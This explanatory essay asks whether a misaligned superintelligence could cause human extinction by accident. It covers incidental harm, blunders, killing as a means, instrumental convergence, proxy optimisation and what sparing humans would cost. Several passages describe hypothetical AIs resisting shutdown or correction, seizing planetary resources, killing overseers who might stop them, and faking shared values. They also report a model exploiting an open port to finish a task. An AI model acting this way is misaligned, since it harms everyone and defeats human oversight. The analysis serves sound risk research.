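# Could a misaligned superintelligence cause human extinction by accident?

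## What would count as an accidental extinction?

Accidental extinction by artificial intelligence is a hypothetical outcome in which an AI far more capable than people kills every human without aiming to. In one of the two main versions, the AI's work uses up or destroys what humans need to live, such as farmland and clean water. In the other, something the AI makes, such as a disease-causing organism, gets loose. Neither version requires the AI to be hostile. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that a poorly specified objective can produce dangerous behaviour without hostility or consciousness. It is much harder to show that such behaviour could kill everyone than that it could be dangerous, and people who debate the matter often mean different things by "accident".

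### Superintelligence, misalignment and extinction

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science and planning. American officials now use the word more broadly. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, so it includes quite ordinary software. The order also calls for a proposed statutory definition by late November.

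A bill before Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, stays closer to the older sense. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The second criterion treats the power to end humanity as a mark of superintelligence. People dispute whether great intelligence would bring such power, so the definition is better without it.

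An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from what its developers or users intended. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts this with misuse, where the system may work exactly as designed and a person supplies the bad intent, and with systemic risk, which comes out of interactions in complex systems. A misaligned AI need not have a sinister goal. It may have a dull one, close to what its developers asked for but wrong in some detail. (The claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, dull ones included, is known as the orthogonality thesis.)

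Extinction means the death of every human. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this is a strict standard, since a disaster that killed billions would not meet it if anyone survived. The usual threshold for a catastrophe is much lower. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm. In a world of some eight billion people, that is roughly one person in a thousand, or fewer.

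Survivors are the difficulty for any extinction argument. People live scattered across continents and islands, they depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, and some of them adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore break the path to extinction into steps. A hazardous process begins, it has large effects in the physical world, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and then whatever might have kept some people alive fails as well. Each step needs its own evidence. They write *Q* for the probability that humanity avoids extinction once a given hazardous process *F* is under way, so that

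P(extinction | *F*) = 1 − *Q*.

The equation is true by definition, and Sienicki and Sienicki attach no numbers to it. It is useful because it separates *F* from *Q*, which are easy to confuse. Evidence that an AI could start a terrible process is evidence about *F* but does not settle *Q*. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish extinction from losing the ability to reproduce, which might or might not lead to extinction, and from permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, with no real influence over the future.

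### Four cases with one factory

Suppose a company puts a superintelligent AI in charge of a ball bearing factory and gives it the objective of raising output, with no term for human welfare. Some years later, everyone is dead. This could have happened in at least four different ways.

The AI might have worked out that higher output required more land, power and cooling water, and expanded until farming failed. It would have foreseen the famine, but because its objective gave no weight to human lives, the famine would not have changed its plan. This is *incidental harm*, which the AI foresees but neither wants nor cares enough to avoid. Here, an AI cares about human survival if the prospect of people dying changes what it does, whether or not it feels anything.

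Or the AI might have made a mistake, called a *blunder* here. It ran a laboratory to find a cheaper way to treat the factory's waste, and an organism used in the work escaped and turned out to be lethal to people. The AI had not predicted this, and may have been worse off as a result, since the factory's customers, suppliers and repair crews died too.

A third possibility is that the AI expected its managers to cap production or switch it off, and killed people because it calculated that output would be higher with nobody left to do so. This is *killing as a means*, and it is not an accident, because the deaths were part of the plan even though the AI had no grudge against anyone. If the first attempt had left survivors who could interfere, the AI would have had a reason to try again.

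Finally, the famine may have been a *system-wide by-product*. In this case, thousands of factories, mines and shipping firms each had an AI manager, and each took a little more land and water every year because its competitors did, until none was left for farms. No firm could have caused the famine alone, and closing any one of them would have changed almost nothing.

A pathogen could kill people in either the blunder or the killing as a means, and the organism and the death toll might be identical. Only the blunder is an accident, because nobody wanted the organism to escape, whereas in the killing as a means the AI made it in order to remove people. After a blunder, an AI whose factory depends on people has good reason to help contain the outbreak, but an AI that released the disease on purpose has reason to obstruct doctors and hunt for the places the disease missed. Evidence that a determined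 attacker could kill everyone therefore does not show that an accidental escape could.

Some cases are only partly accidental. An AI might make a dangerous organism to hold in reserve as a threat, then lose control of it. The escape would be an accident, but only an AI already prepared to kill would have been in a position to make that mistake.

### Omnicide with and without intent

Critch and Tsimerman (2025) draw the line slightly differently in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. They use "omnicide" for an event that kills all or almost all humans. They class an omnicide as unintentional if no intent to kill lay behind it, and otherwise sort it by who held the intent: states, other institutions, individuals, or AI systems. A scenario that fits more than one category goes into the first that fits. They leave out extinction through infertility or falling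 birth rates because they are concerned with people being killed.

Their unintentional scenario is economic. It starts in 2026, with language models handling routine business correspondence. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and many people come to regard them as friends because they are good company. By 2028 or 2029, people widely debate whether robots deserve moral rights, and some jurisdictions grant them. AI systems first advise politicians and later hold office. In 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon become the main producers and consumers of goods. People lose their economic influence and then their electoral influence. In region after region, solar panels and machine infrastructure become more profitable than crops. Food runs short, and in places pollution rises to levels that poison humans but don't affect machines. People protest, but they have no economic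 or political power. Within a few years after the world abandons agriculture, most of the remaining people have starved or died of other side effects.

Critch and Tsimerman offer this as an answer to people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and they do not present it as inevitable. In the factory example's terms, it is a system-wide by-product, and it does not require a single superintelligence with a faulty goal. In their telling, many of those involved accept the deaths as an unavoidable side effect of industrial progress, so their use of "unintentional" covers deaths that people foresaw.

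The scenario has two weaknesses as an example of accidental extinction. First, when some of the protesters turn violent, the machines deliberately kill them "as pests". Critch and Tsimerman borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a plan to kill a few people that ends up killing nearly everyone counts as intentional throughout. Their scenario may fall outside that rule because the killings don't cause the famine, but they do remove people who were trying to end it. Second, Critch and Tsimerman introduce the scenario as one in which all humans die, but by its end only "most remaining humans" have died, which may be enough for omnicide but not for extinction.

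It can also be hard to tell whether an extinction classed as intentional was really an accident. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario of intentional omnicide by AI, a ruling group of AI systems eventually harvests the living world, including humans, for building material and fuel. They class this as intent to kill. But the systems' goal at that point is to obtain carbon, and the deaths result from how they get it, so someone else could reasonably call the harm incidental. An AI that is merely indifferent to people is the hardest kind to classify in a scheme that sorts first by intent.

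### The dispute over the word "accident"

Much writing on AI policy uses "accident" more narrowly. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) discusses machine-learning systems that fail unpredictably because they are fragile, and the consequences when hospitals or power plants use them. The factory AI that expands over farmland falls outside this usage because it succeeds at the wrong thing. Chin treats intent and competence as separate dimensions of a risk, so a model can fail at something people want or succeed at something they do not want.

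The broader usage pairs accidents with misuse. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) described this pairing as the prevailing approach and proposed a third, structural perspective. In the paper, misuse means that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they are malicious. Accidents are harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Both categories focus on the final cause of a harm. The structural perspective considers earlier causes, namely the incentives and pressures that technology creates and that shape its use.

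Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of Europe's railways before the First World War. On one contested reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. The trains ran as designed, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. They apply the same thinking to a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

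In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger argued that both words are misleading about existential risk ("x-risk"). He thinks "accident" wrongly excuses developers by suggesting that the event was unpredictable, when the danger is painfully obvious and they are not taking it seriously enough. In the discussion below his post, he wrote that "A known side-effect is not an accident." He objects to "misuse" because it suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world but many people will accept some risk of doing so for a large personal gain. He thinks most existential risk from AI is structural, as with climate change.

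Several people who replied to Krueger understood the word "accident" differently than he did. John Wentworth said he associates it with industrial accidents, in which a risk was obvious but nobody actually mitigated it. Rohin Shah said that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, and that "structural" may be the more forgiving word because it implies that no particular person or firm was at fault. Rob Bensinger complained that "accident" sounds minor, like breaking a plate. Steven Byrnes wanted a way to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on from one that does so because they wanted it to. He said newcomers tend to assume he means the second kind, however often he tells them otherwise. But he agreed that accident and misuse do not cover every case. For example, two countries might each tell an AI to win a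 war, and the two systems together might kill everyone.

Krueger's critics have the stronger case on ordinary usage, since people do get blamed for accidents. But his remark about known side effects matters more here, because it exposes an ambiguity throughout the exchange about whose intentions and foresight count. Byrnes has in mind what the developers intended. By that standard all four factory stories are accidents, even the one in which the AI kills people to protect its output, because the company wanted only ball bearings. The stories differ when judged by what the AI foresaw and aimed at. The blunder is an accident in the full sense, incidental harm is accidental only in the loose sense that nobody sought the deaths, and killing as a means is not accidental at all. We therefore can't infer what the AI planned from the fact that its developers meant no harm.

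### What plausibility depends on

The possibility of accidental extinction depends on whether the AI's activity would harm people, whether the AI would foresee the harm and care enough to change its plans, and whether the harm would reach everyone.

Incidental harm occurs when an AI foresees the damage it will cause and proceeds anyway, whereas a blunder occurs when it fails to foresee the damage. Concern for people is only a partial protection against blunders, because an AI cannot avoid harm it has not predicted. Greater intelligence gives an AI more power to do damage on a planetary scale, but it should also make such damage harder to overlook. A blunder that ends humanity would have to escape the notice of a system that predicts better than any human, despite its enormous effects. Incidental harm does not depend on the AI overlooking anything, but even a modest concern for human survival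 might be enough to prevent it if sparing people required the AI to give up little.

In every case, the harm must reach everyone, and this is the requirement sceptics rely on most. A RAND study's lead author has said that none of the extinction scenarios it examined could happen by accident.

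## Why would an AI with an unrelated goal destroy what humans need to live?

An AI whose goal has nothing to do with people could still need the things people need to live. Energy, land, water and metal are useful for making ball bearings, proving theorems or exploring space. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would therefore seek some of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. He wrote that even a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off and would gather resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took special precautions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea, usually called *instrumental convergence*, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

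An agent can want resources without taking so many that people die, so the argument for incidental harm needs further premises. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave most of them in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), which considers an AI completely indifferent to humans.

### The argument from indifference

In steps, the argument is as follows.

1. The AI has a goal that it can always achieve more fully, or more surely, with more resources, and the goal gives no weight to human survival.
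2. The AI pursues that goal consistently and over a long period.
3. The AI can gather resources on the scale of a planet, and nobody can stop it.
4. Those resources include things people need to live, or the AI's industry ruins such things as a by-product.
5. Taking or ruining them gains the AI more than it costs.

People therefore lose what they need to live, and if the loss reaches everywhere, everyone dies.

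Soares argues that an AI wouldn't necessarily leave people alone and mine asteroids just because space holds far more energy and material than the Earth. It could take the Earth's resources as well, provided that they were worth more than the effort of collecting them. He adds that an AI that enclosed the sun to capture its light would freeze the Earth without touching anyone on it.

His first example of a resource is the energy in living things. He recalls, without having rechecked the calculation, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. That is about right for land, where each square metre carries roughly 7 kg of dry living matter. Burning it would release about 130 megajoules, compared with about 16 megajoules from an average day of sunlight. But the AI could burn it only once, gaining about eight days' worth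 of sunlight, and human bodies hold only about one part in ten thousand of the carbon in living things. An AI would have a much better reason to want the land under the forests and fields, because it could keep collecting sunlight there.

Soares also argues that the AI would have reason to kill people early, because people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival to it. That may be true, but those deaths would be a means to the AI's goal, not a side effect of pursuing it.

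Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the same institute, made this argument for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use orangutans as a comparison, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Most people wish orangutans no harm and would like them to thrive, yet people clear their forests for the land. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares described AI systems rearranging the world for their own purposes, "and we die as a side effect". The book's online supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, calls this the most likely result of a rush to build smarter-than-human AI.

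The orangutan comparison supports the claim that a powerful species can ruin a weaker one's habitat without malice. It doesn't show that such ruin is usually complete, since orangutans still exist. Soares makes a similar comparison with horses, whose numbers fell steeply once people had cars. He says the remaining horses are alive because some people like having them around. An AI with even a slight liking for people might keep some of them alive too, so the argument depends on the AI being completely indifferent to people.

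### How strongly would an AI pursue resources?

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, doubts that advanced AI systems would pursue goals in the way the argument requires. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she accepts that a *utility maximiser*, a system that always does whatever best serves a single consistent measure of how good outcomes are, would often try to control everything it could. But she argues that no physical system can maximise utility perfectly, because the calculations are too hard to carry out, and that a system can be useful without coming close.

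Grace pictures thermostats that go to different lengths to control temperature. The simplest turns the heating on and off, a cleverer one also opens the windows, and the most extreme upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A house-tidying robot could be closer to the simplest thermostat. It might consist of a vast number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", that together tidy the house without the robot searching for new ways to do it. Such a robot would have no tendency to seize the neighbours' electricity.

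Her economic argument is that if strong maximisers tend to cause destruction, weaker ones will cause smaller problems for their owners, so customers will prefer less goal-directed systems. She observes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. Because some of the damage falls on people other than the buyer, she expects the market to produce more goal-directedness than would be good for society, though not necessarily a very high degree of it.

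Grace says an AI has little reason to transform the planet unless it cares a good deal about the distant future. Similarly, a player who cares only about winning her current timed chess game shouldn't spend the hour earning money for better chess lessons. Businesses plan years ahead but seldom a century ahead, so they may have little reason to train AI systems with very long time horizons.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to become more persistent than this. AI Frontiers recounts one of their examples, in which OpenAI's o1 model had to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems. The programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers, but the model found an open port, used it to start the server and completed the task. A machine with only fixed reflexes would probably have stopped, so the example is evidence against the idea that useful systems won't look for new ways to reach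 a goal. But because the model was finishing one short task, the example is only weak evidence about whether an AI would keep accumulating resources for decades.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the formal case for instrumental convergence in *Instrumental Divergence*, asking what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He found a tendency towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or keep more options open later. He did not find a general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that his results give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

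David Thorstad's *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* criticises a family of mathematical results about AI and power. The best known are Alexander Turner's, which formally define "power-seeking" and show that in certain environments the best strategy for most goals keeps options open. Keeping options open falls far short of disempowering humanity. The results also describe the best possible strategy for a goal, which a trained AI may not follow. Thorstad's broader objection is that resources may be useful to almost any agent without almost every agent wanting enough of them to cause a catastrophe.

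These objections weaken the claim that nearly any goal would lead to disaster, but they are less convincing against claims about particular goals. Nobody will pick an AI's goals at random, and some of the goals people would pay for are open-ended. Grace herself gives the example of an AI whose only objective is to maximise a company's revenue, which could serve the company well for a time before it harmed society. The ball bearing factory's AI has a goal of this type, because it can always make another bearing. But it might plan only a short time ahead or pursue output in a limited way, and then the first two premises would not both hold.

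Training could also produce an AI that wants resources for their own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that earns a large reward, *M*, whenever it reaches its real goal. After each success, it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can succeed again. Suppose the designers slightly misjudge the rewards and give the agent *M*/20 for each step it spends at an intermediate stage meant only as a means to the goal. If *M* is 100 and each cycle takes 1,000 steps, reaching the real goal repeatedly earns about 0.1 per step, while waiting at the intermediate stage earns 5 per step, so the agent does best by staying there for ever.

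This is a simplified example, and its delay was chosen to make the error harmful, which it would not be with other delays. The factory's designers might well reward an AI for securing steel and electricity because it needs them to make bearings. If they set that reward slightly too high, the AI could keep stockpiling them long after this had stopped helping it make anything.

### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

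Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of an AI asked to reverse the acidification of the oceans. The people asking know that objectives can go wrong, so they require that the by-products be non-toxic and that no fish be harmed. The AI devises a catalyst that restores the oceans through a very fast chemical reaction. The reaction meets every condition, but it uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, which nobody had thought to mention, and everyone slowly suffocates.

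The chemistry in Russell's example is not convincing. Losing a quarter of the oxygen would leave people at sea level with about as much as they now breathe at 2,400 metres, which is lower than Bogotá. The loss would have to be closer to half for sea-level air to resemble that of the highest permanent towns. The oxygen would also need something to combine with. Burning every living thing on land and all the organic matter in the soil would use up less than 1% of it, so the catalyst would need a much larger supply of material, such as the iron in rocks. The example is more useful as an illustration of how a careful list of conditions can fail than as a forecast.

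It is also an example of incidental harm, unlike another that Russell has used, in which an AI kills people as a means to its goal. In a *New York Times* article excerpted in The Lowdown Blog's *Stuart Russell reports in the New York Times* (2019), he imagines a climate-control system that must return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and decides to reduce the human population to zero.

Leaving something out of an AI's objective can do so much harm because nothing in the objective limits how far the AI goes. If the objective gives oxygen no value, using it for even a slight gain scores higher than leaving it in the air. A person doing the same job would stop at some point because people care about many things. Russell told CNN (2023) that nearly all AI so far works by putting in a fixed objective and letting the machine figure out how to achieve it.

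*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this reasoning into a mathematical model. A human values *L* attributes of the world and is better off with more of any of them. The human gives a robot an objective, the *proxy*, that includes only *J* of those attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so beyond some point the robot can increase one only by reducing another. The robot then increases the proxy as much as it can.

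Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue (*R*), the quality of engagement (*E*), the diversity of content (*D*) and the well-being of the community (*W*). The true value is the sum of the four, and users' limited attention sets the constraint:

*U* = *R* + *E* + *D* + *W*, where *R*² + *E*² + *D*² + *W*² ≤ 100.

Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers put only *R* and *E* into the proxy. Suppose *R* and *E* start at 1, *D* and *W* start at 7, none of the four can fall below zero, and the robot raises *R* and *E* together.

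| Proxy (*R* + *E*) | Left out (*D* + *W*) | True value (*U*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 6.0 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 12.0 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 14.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 14.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 |

At first the robot raises the true value, because the system started with too little revenue and engagement. The true value peaks at 20 and then falls below where it started. The last step is the most wasteful, since the robot gives up all the remaining diversity and well-being to raise the proxy by about 1%. Someone who checked only the early results would have concluded that the objective was good.

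Their first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle down to a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum in that state. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy's value, so the state would not be final.

An attribute ending at its minimum is not always terrible. In the table, the designers lose only about 2 points compared with doing nothing, because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero and the sum lets revenue make up for them. If *D* stood for food, it would make no sense to add it to revenue, since no amount of revenue makes up for having nothing to eat. The second theorem gives a condition for unlimited loss. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad.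 Formally, the set of possible states with value at least *u* must be compact (closed and bounded) for every *u*. If this condition holds and at least one of the missing attributes can fall low enough, optimizing an incomplete proxy will eventually bring the human down to any given level of misery.

The proof depends on assumptions that the real world might not meet. The proxy must keep rising with each attribute it includes, so the theorem does not cover an order for exactly a million bearings, though an AI might still gather resources to become more certain that it had counted correctly. Everything people value must compete for the same limited resources, whereas in reality some of it hardly competes with a factory. And the robot must increase its objective as far as possible, with nobody changing the objective or stopping the robot.

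The result changes if that last assumption is changed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the human gains if the robot somehow keeps every attribute the proxy leaves out unchanged, which is the idea behind side-effect penalties. The human also gains by regularly updating the proxy to name whatever matters most at the time. But this second remedy works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, lets the human revise its objective, and changes the world slowly enough for the human to keep up. A superintelligence that resists correction or acts much faster than people can respond would not meet these conditions. In the worst case they consider, where the robot may destroy an unlimited amount of something valuable for a tiny gain, the human's best option is to switch it off immediately.

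Grace raises a different objection, that leaving out a whole value may be the wrong kind of mistake to worry about. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, since a future that lacked just one of them, such as the dislike of boredom, could be worthless. Grace points out that a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but image generators that learn from photographs almost never do. Likewise, a person writing down human values might forget boredom, but an AI that learned them from many examples might get them all slightly wrong without making a disastrous mistake.

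Grace's point is a good one for systems that learn what people value, and it makes Russell's ocean story less representative than it would have been when programmers wrote objectives by hand. It is less reassuring about an AI trained mainly to produce results, because the measure of results may leave out things people value. She also acknowledges that training might produce an AI that only pretends to share people's values and whose real goals could be almost anything.

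Soares thinks small errors can grow. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he said that a taste for sugar and fat once led humans to eat healthily, but led them to Oreos and Doritos when technology gave them more choices. There had always been a gap between what evolution selected for and what people wanted, but it only showed once people had the power to get more of what they wanted. Evolution is much cruder than training an AI on examples, so we can't use the comparison to estimate how large the gap would be in an AI. But it does suggest that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of how an AI would behave with far more power.

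### Can a model show that extreme optimisation kills everyone?

A theorem that utility falls does not prove that humanity would die out. *Extinction Risks from AI*, by Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, examines the stronger claim that humanity would die out if an AI pursued virtually any specified goal to the extreme. The paper calls this Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the economist's warning that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It takes no position on whether the law is true. Even if it were, it would apply only in the limit of unbounded optimisation and would leave open how much optimisation is dangerous.

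The argument they examine is close to the one from indifference. Any attempt to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "human" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics. An AI with a flawed goal has an incentive to disrupt its surroundings, since it can take almost anything apart for resources, and people depend on their bodies and surroundings to survive. Restrictions on the AI would not hold a powerful enough system, which could work through people or other organisations, build copies or tools, disable the restrictions, or do something its designers had not foreseen. (They also mention that people might object to the disruption and that the AI might kill them first, which again is killing as a means.)

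Kovarik and colleagues then ask what a model would need in order to test this argument. They give the example of a rocket aimed at the moon, which a sceptic predicts will miss because the moon moves. A model of the flight can be inaccurate in many ways and still help test that prediction, but it must include the moon's motion.

A useful model of extinction would have to represent people as things made of smaller parts, without "human" or "harm" as built-in labels. The AI would have to be able to alter or dismantle virtually any part of the model's world, and to use at least one of the ways around restrictions that the argument describes. Some outcomes would have to correspond to human extinction, and the designers must have tried to make the model resemble reality. The boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, in which an AI went round in circles collecting points, is not a useful model because nothing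 that happens in it could correspond to human extinction.

By this standard, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model cannot settle the question either. It represents community well-being as a number that the robot can lower, without specifying how the robot does so or whether anyone could survive. The model explains why an optimiser would sacrifice what its objective omits, but whether this would kill everyone depends on physical facts about people and the planet that the model does not include.

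A model rich enough to pass the test may be too complicated for anyone to solve. Kovarik and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that present scientific methods cannot show whether the danger is real. If so, the lack of a proof would not mean that people were safe, and those who warn of extinction would have no proof to offer. But researchers can still test individual steps of the argument. For example, testing the claim that unlimited growth would make the Earth uninhabitable as a by-product takes only some basic physics.

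### How much growth would overheat the Earth?

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. An AI that kept expanding its industry would therefore warm the planet, even without burning fossil fuels, if it used energy that would not otherwise have reached the Earth's surface or air. Nuclear reactors would supply such energy, and so would satellites that collected sunlight in space and beamed it down.

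Sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre at the top of the atmosphere. The Earth intercepts this light over a disc of 1.27 × 10¹⁴ square metres and reflects about 30% of it, so it absorbs roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Humanity uses around 600 exajoules of energy a year, or some 2 × 10¹³ watts. The Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the sun, so waste heat from human energy use now has almost no effect on the global climate.

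To stay at a steady temperature, the Earth must send as much energy into space as it takes in. The energy it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Seen from space, the Earth radiates like a body at about 255 kelvin (−18 °C), although greenhouse gases keep the surface some 33 degrees warmer. If extra heat equals a fraction *f* of the absorbed sunlight, the radiating temperature becomes

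*T* = 255 × (1 + *f*)^(1/4).

| Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of today's energy use | Doublings | Rise in radiating temperature | Time at 2% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 5.9 | 0.6 K | about 205 years |
| 10% | 600 | 9.2 | 6 K | about 320 years |
| 100% | 6,000 | 12.6 | 48 K | about 440 years |

The exponential growth matters more than the exact dates. If an AI's industry doubled every year, the heat it produced would rise from a tenth of what Earth gets from the sun to the same amount in a little over three years. Someone watching the temperature would have seen hardly any change for most of the time before that.

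These figures leave out feedbacks, which would probably make the warming worse. Added heat of 10% is about 24 watts per square metre, or six times the effect of doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. Climate scientists' best estimate is that one doubling eventually warms the surface by about 3 °C, so simple scaling gives 18 °C instead of 6 °C. Simple scaling is unreliable for a change this large, but it shows that 6 °C is likely to be an underestimate. Added heat of 100% would bring the average surface temperature to around 63 °C even without feedbacks. With them, the oceans might begin to boil away, because there is a limit to how much heat a planet with a moist atmosphere can radiate.

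In the 10% case, much of the tropics would become deadly and farming would fail across large regions, but some people might survive near the poles. In the 100% case, nobody could live outdoors, and survivors would need cooled shelters for as long as the heat lasted. Waste heat could therefore kill everyone, but only after growth had continued well past the point of global catastrophe.

Solar panels on the ground, by contrast, add heat to the planet only to the extent that they are darker than whatever they cover. The ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight that hits them and turned it into heat anyway. The panels send some of that energy through machines first, so the heat appears slightly later and perhaps somewhere else.

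An AI that relied on solar panels would run short of land instead. Panels laid edge to edge, at 20% efficiency and under average sunlight, would supply about 35 watts per square metre. Covering all the world's cropland would supply nearly 30 times humanity's present energy use, a level reached in less than five doublings. Covering all land would supply about 260 times present use, reached after eight doublings. An indifferent AI might not start with farms, since deserts are sunny and often empty, but on these figures solar power would threaten the food supply well before nuclear power overheated the planet.

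Growth might stop long before either limit. Grace notes that some products, such as forks, have little room for improvement, and that technology depends more on whole societies than on individual brilliance. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than any human might likewise have to wait for mines and power stations to be built and experiments to run, however well it planned them. It might also run out of customers, or a hotter planet might make its computers harder to cool.

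The point about cleverness applies best to a single AI only modestly more capable than humans. Grace herself thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, and a large population of them could do the work of a society. An AI with its own robots also wouldn't need customers if its goal were output rather than profit. The need for cooling would limit its expansion, but machines can work in heat that would kill a person, so an AI could keep expanding for some time after the planet became unlivable for people.

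The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares's post, accepted that an AI developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and incidentally kill a great many people. He found it much more plausible that people would die because the by-products of rapid industrialisation ruined the climate than because an AI enclosed the sun. But the AI could avoid the damage by building more slowly on Earth or moving its heavy industry into space, and Christiano thought it would lose very little from the delay.

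## If sparing humans is cheap, would an indifferent AI do it?

An AI that gave human survival no weight at all would not spare people, however few resources it took. Most people who argue about AI takeover agree on this, but they disagree about whether a misaligned AI would be that indifferent. The fewer resources it takes to spare people, the less an AI would have to care about them to do it. Christiano thinks it would have to care very little. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth.

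### What sparing people would cost

Sparing humans would mainly delay an AI. If it could spread through space, it would eventually have billions of galaxies to use, and the Earth's materials would add almost nothing to that. But the universe is expanding, and every year a few more galaxies pass beyond the reach of any spacecraft launched from here. An AI that slowed down to protect people would permanently lose the galaxies that moved out of reach during the delay.

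*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (David Matolcsi, 2024) cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay loses about three galaxies, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. At that rate, Christiano's range covers delays from two days to five years. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI down by closer to a month than a year, and a month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion. The loss would be larger if other civilisations were expanding towards us and claiming whatever the AI was slow to reach. Matolcsi puts that loss at no more than one part in 100 million per year of delay, because he thinks any such civilisation must be at least 100 million light years away.

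In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) and the discussion below it, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes how an AI might keep the delay short. Its industry could grow at full speed until it could build shelters for everyone. It would then slow down as much as necessary while it moved people in, and afterwards resume growing, even if that meant boiling the oceans. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month. Leaving the Earth intact would delay the AI longer, though probably by less than a year, and keeping people only as digital copies of their brains might use as little as a trillionth of its resources. Once the expansion was under way, giving humanity a whole star would take almost nothing from the AI by comparison.

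These are guesses about technology that nobody has built, and they apply only to an AI that can leave the Earth and cares about the distant future. An AI confined to this planet would have to give up a much larger share of its resources to spare humans. Cropland makes up roughly a ninth of the world's land, so an AI that ran on solar panels and left the farms alone would lose about a ninth of the power it could otherwise collect. It could reduce the loss by feeding people more efficiently, but it would still need to devote far more than a billionth of its concern to them.

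### Why a low price is not enough

Some people who want AI development to go faster argue that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky disputes this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. The Earth catches about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors but left a gap to keep the Earth lit would lose that fraction of the sun's energy. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Arnault would never miss $77, but that isn't enough to make him send it to you. Even if he gave his money away at random in lots of $77, it would run out after about two billion gifts, and there are many more things than that to spend $77 on.

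People couldn't count on buying the sunlight either. David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them produces everything more efficiently, but his result assumes that both countries go on existing with their land and workers. It doesn't show that an AI would get more from sunlight by leaving it to people and trading with them than by collecting it. Yudkowsky makes the comparison with horses, whose work isn't always worth the hay they eat.

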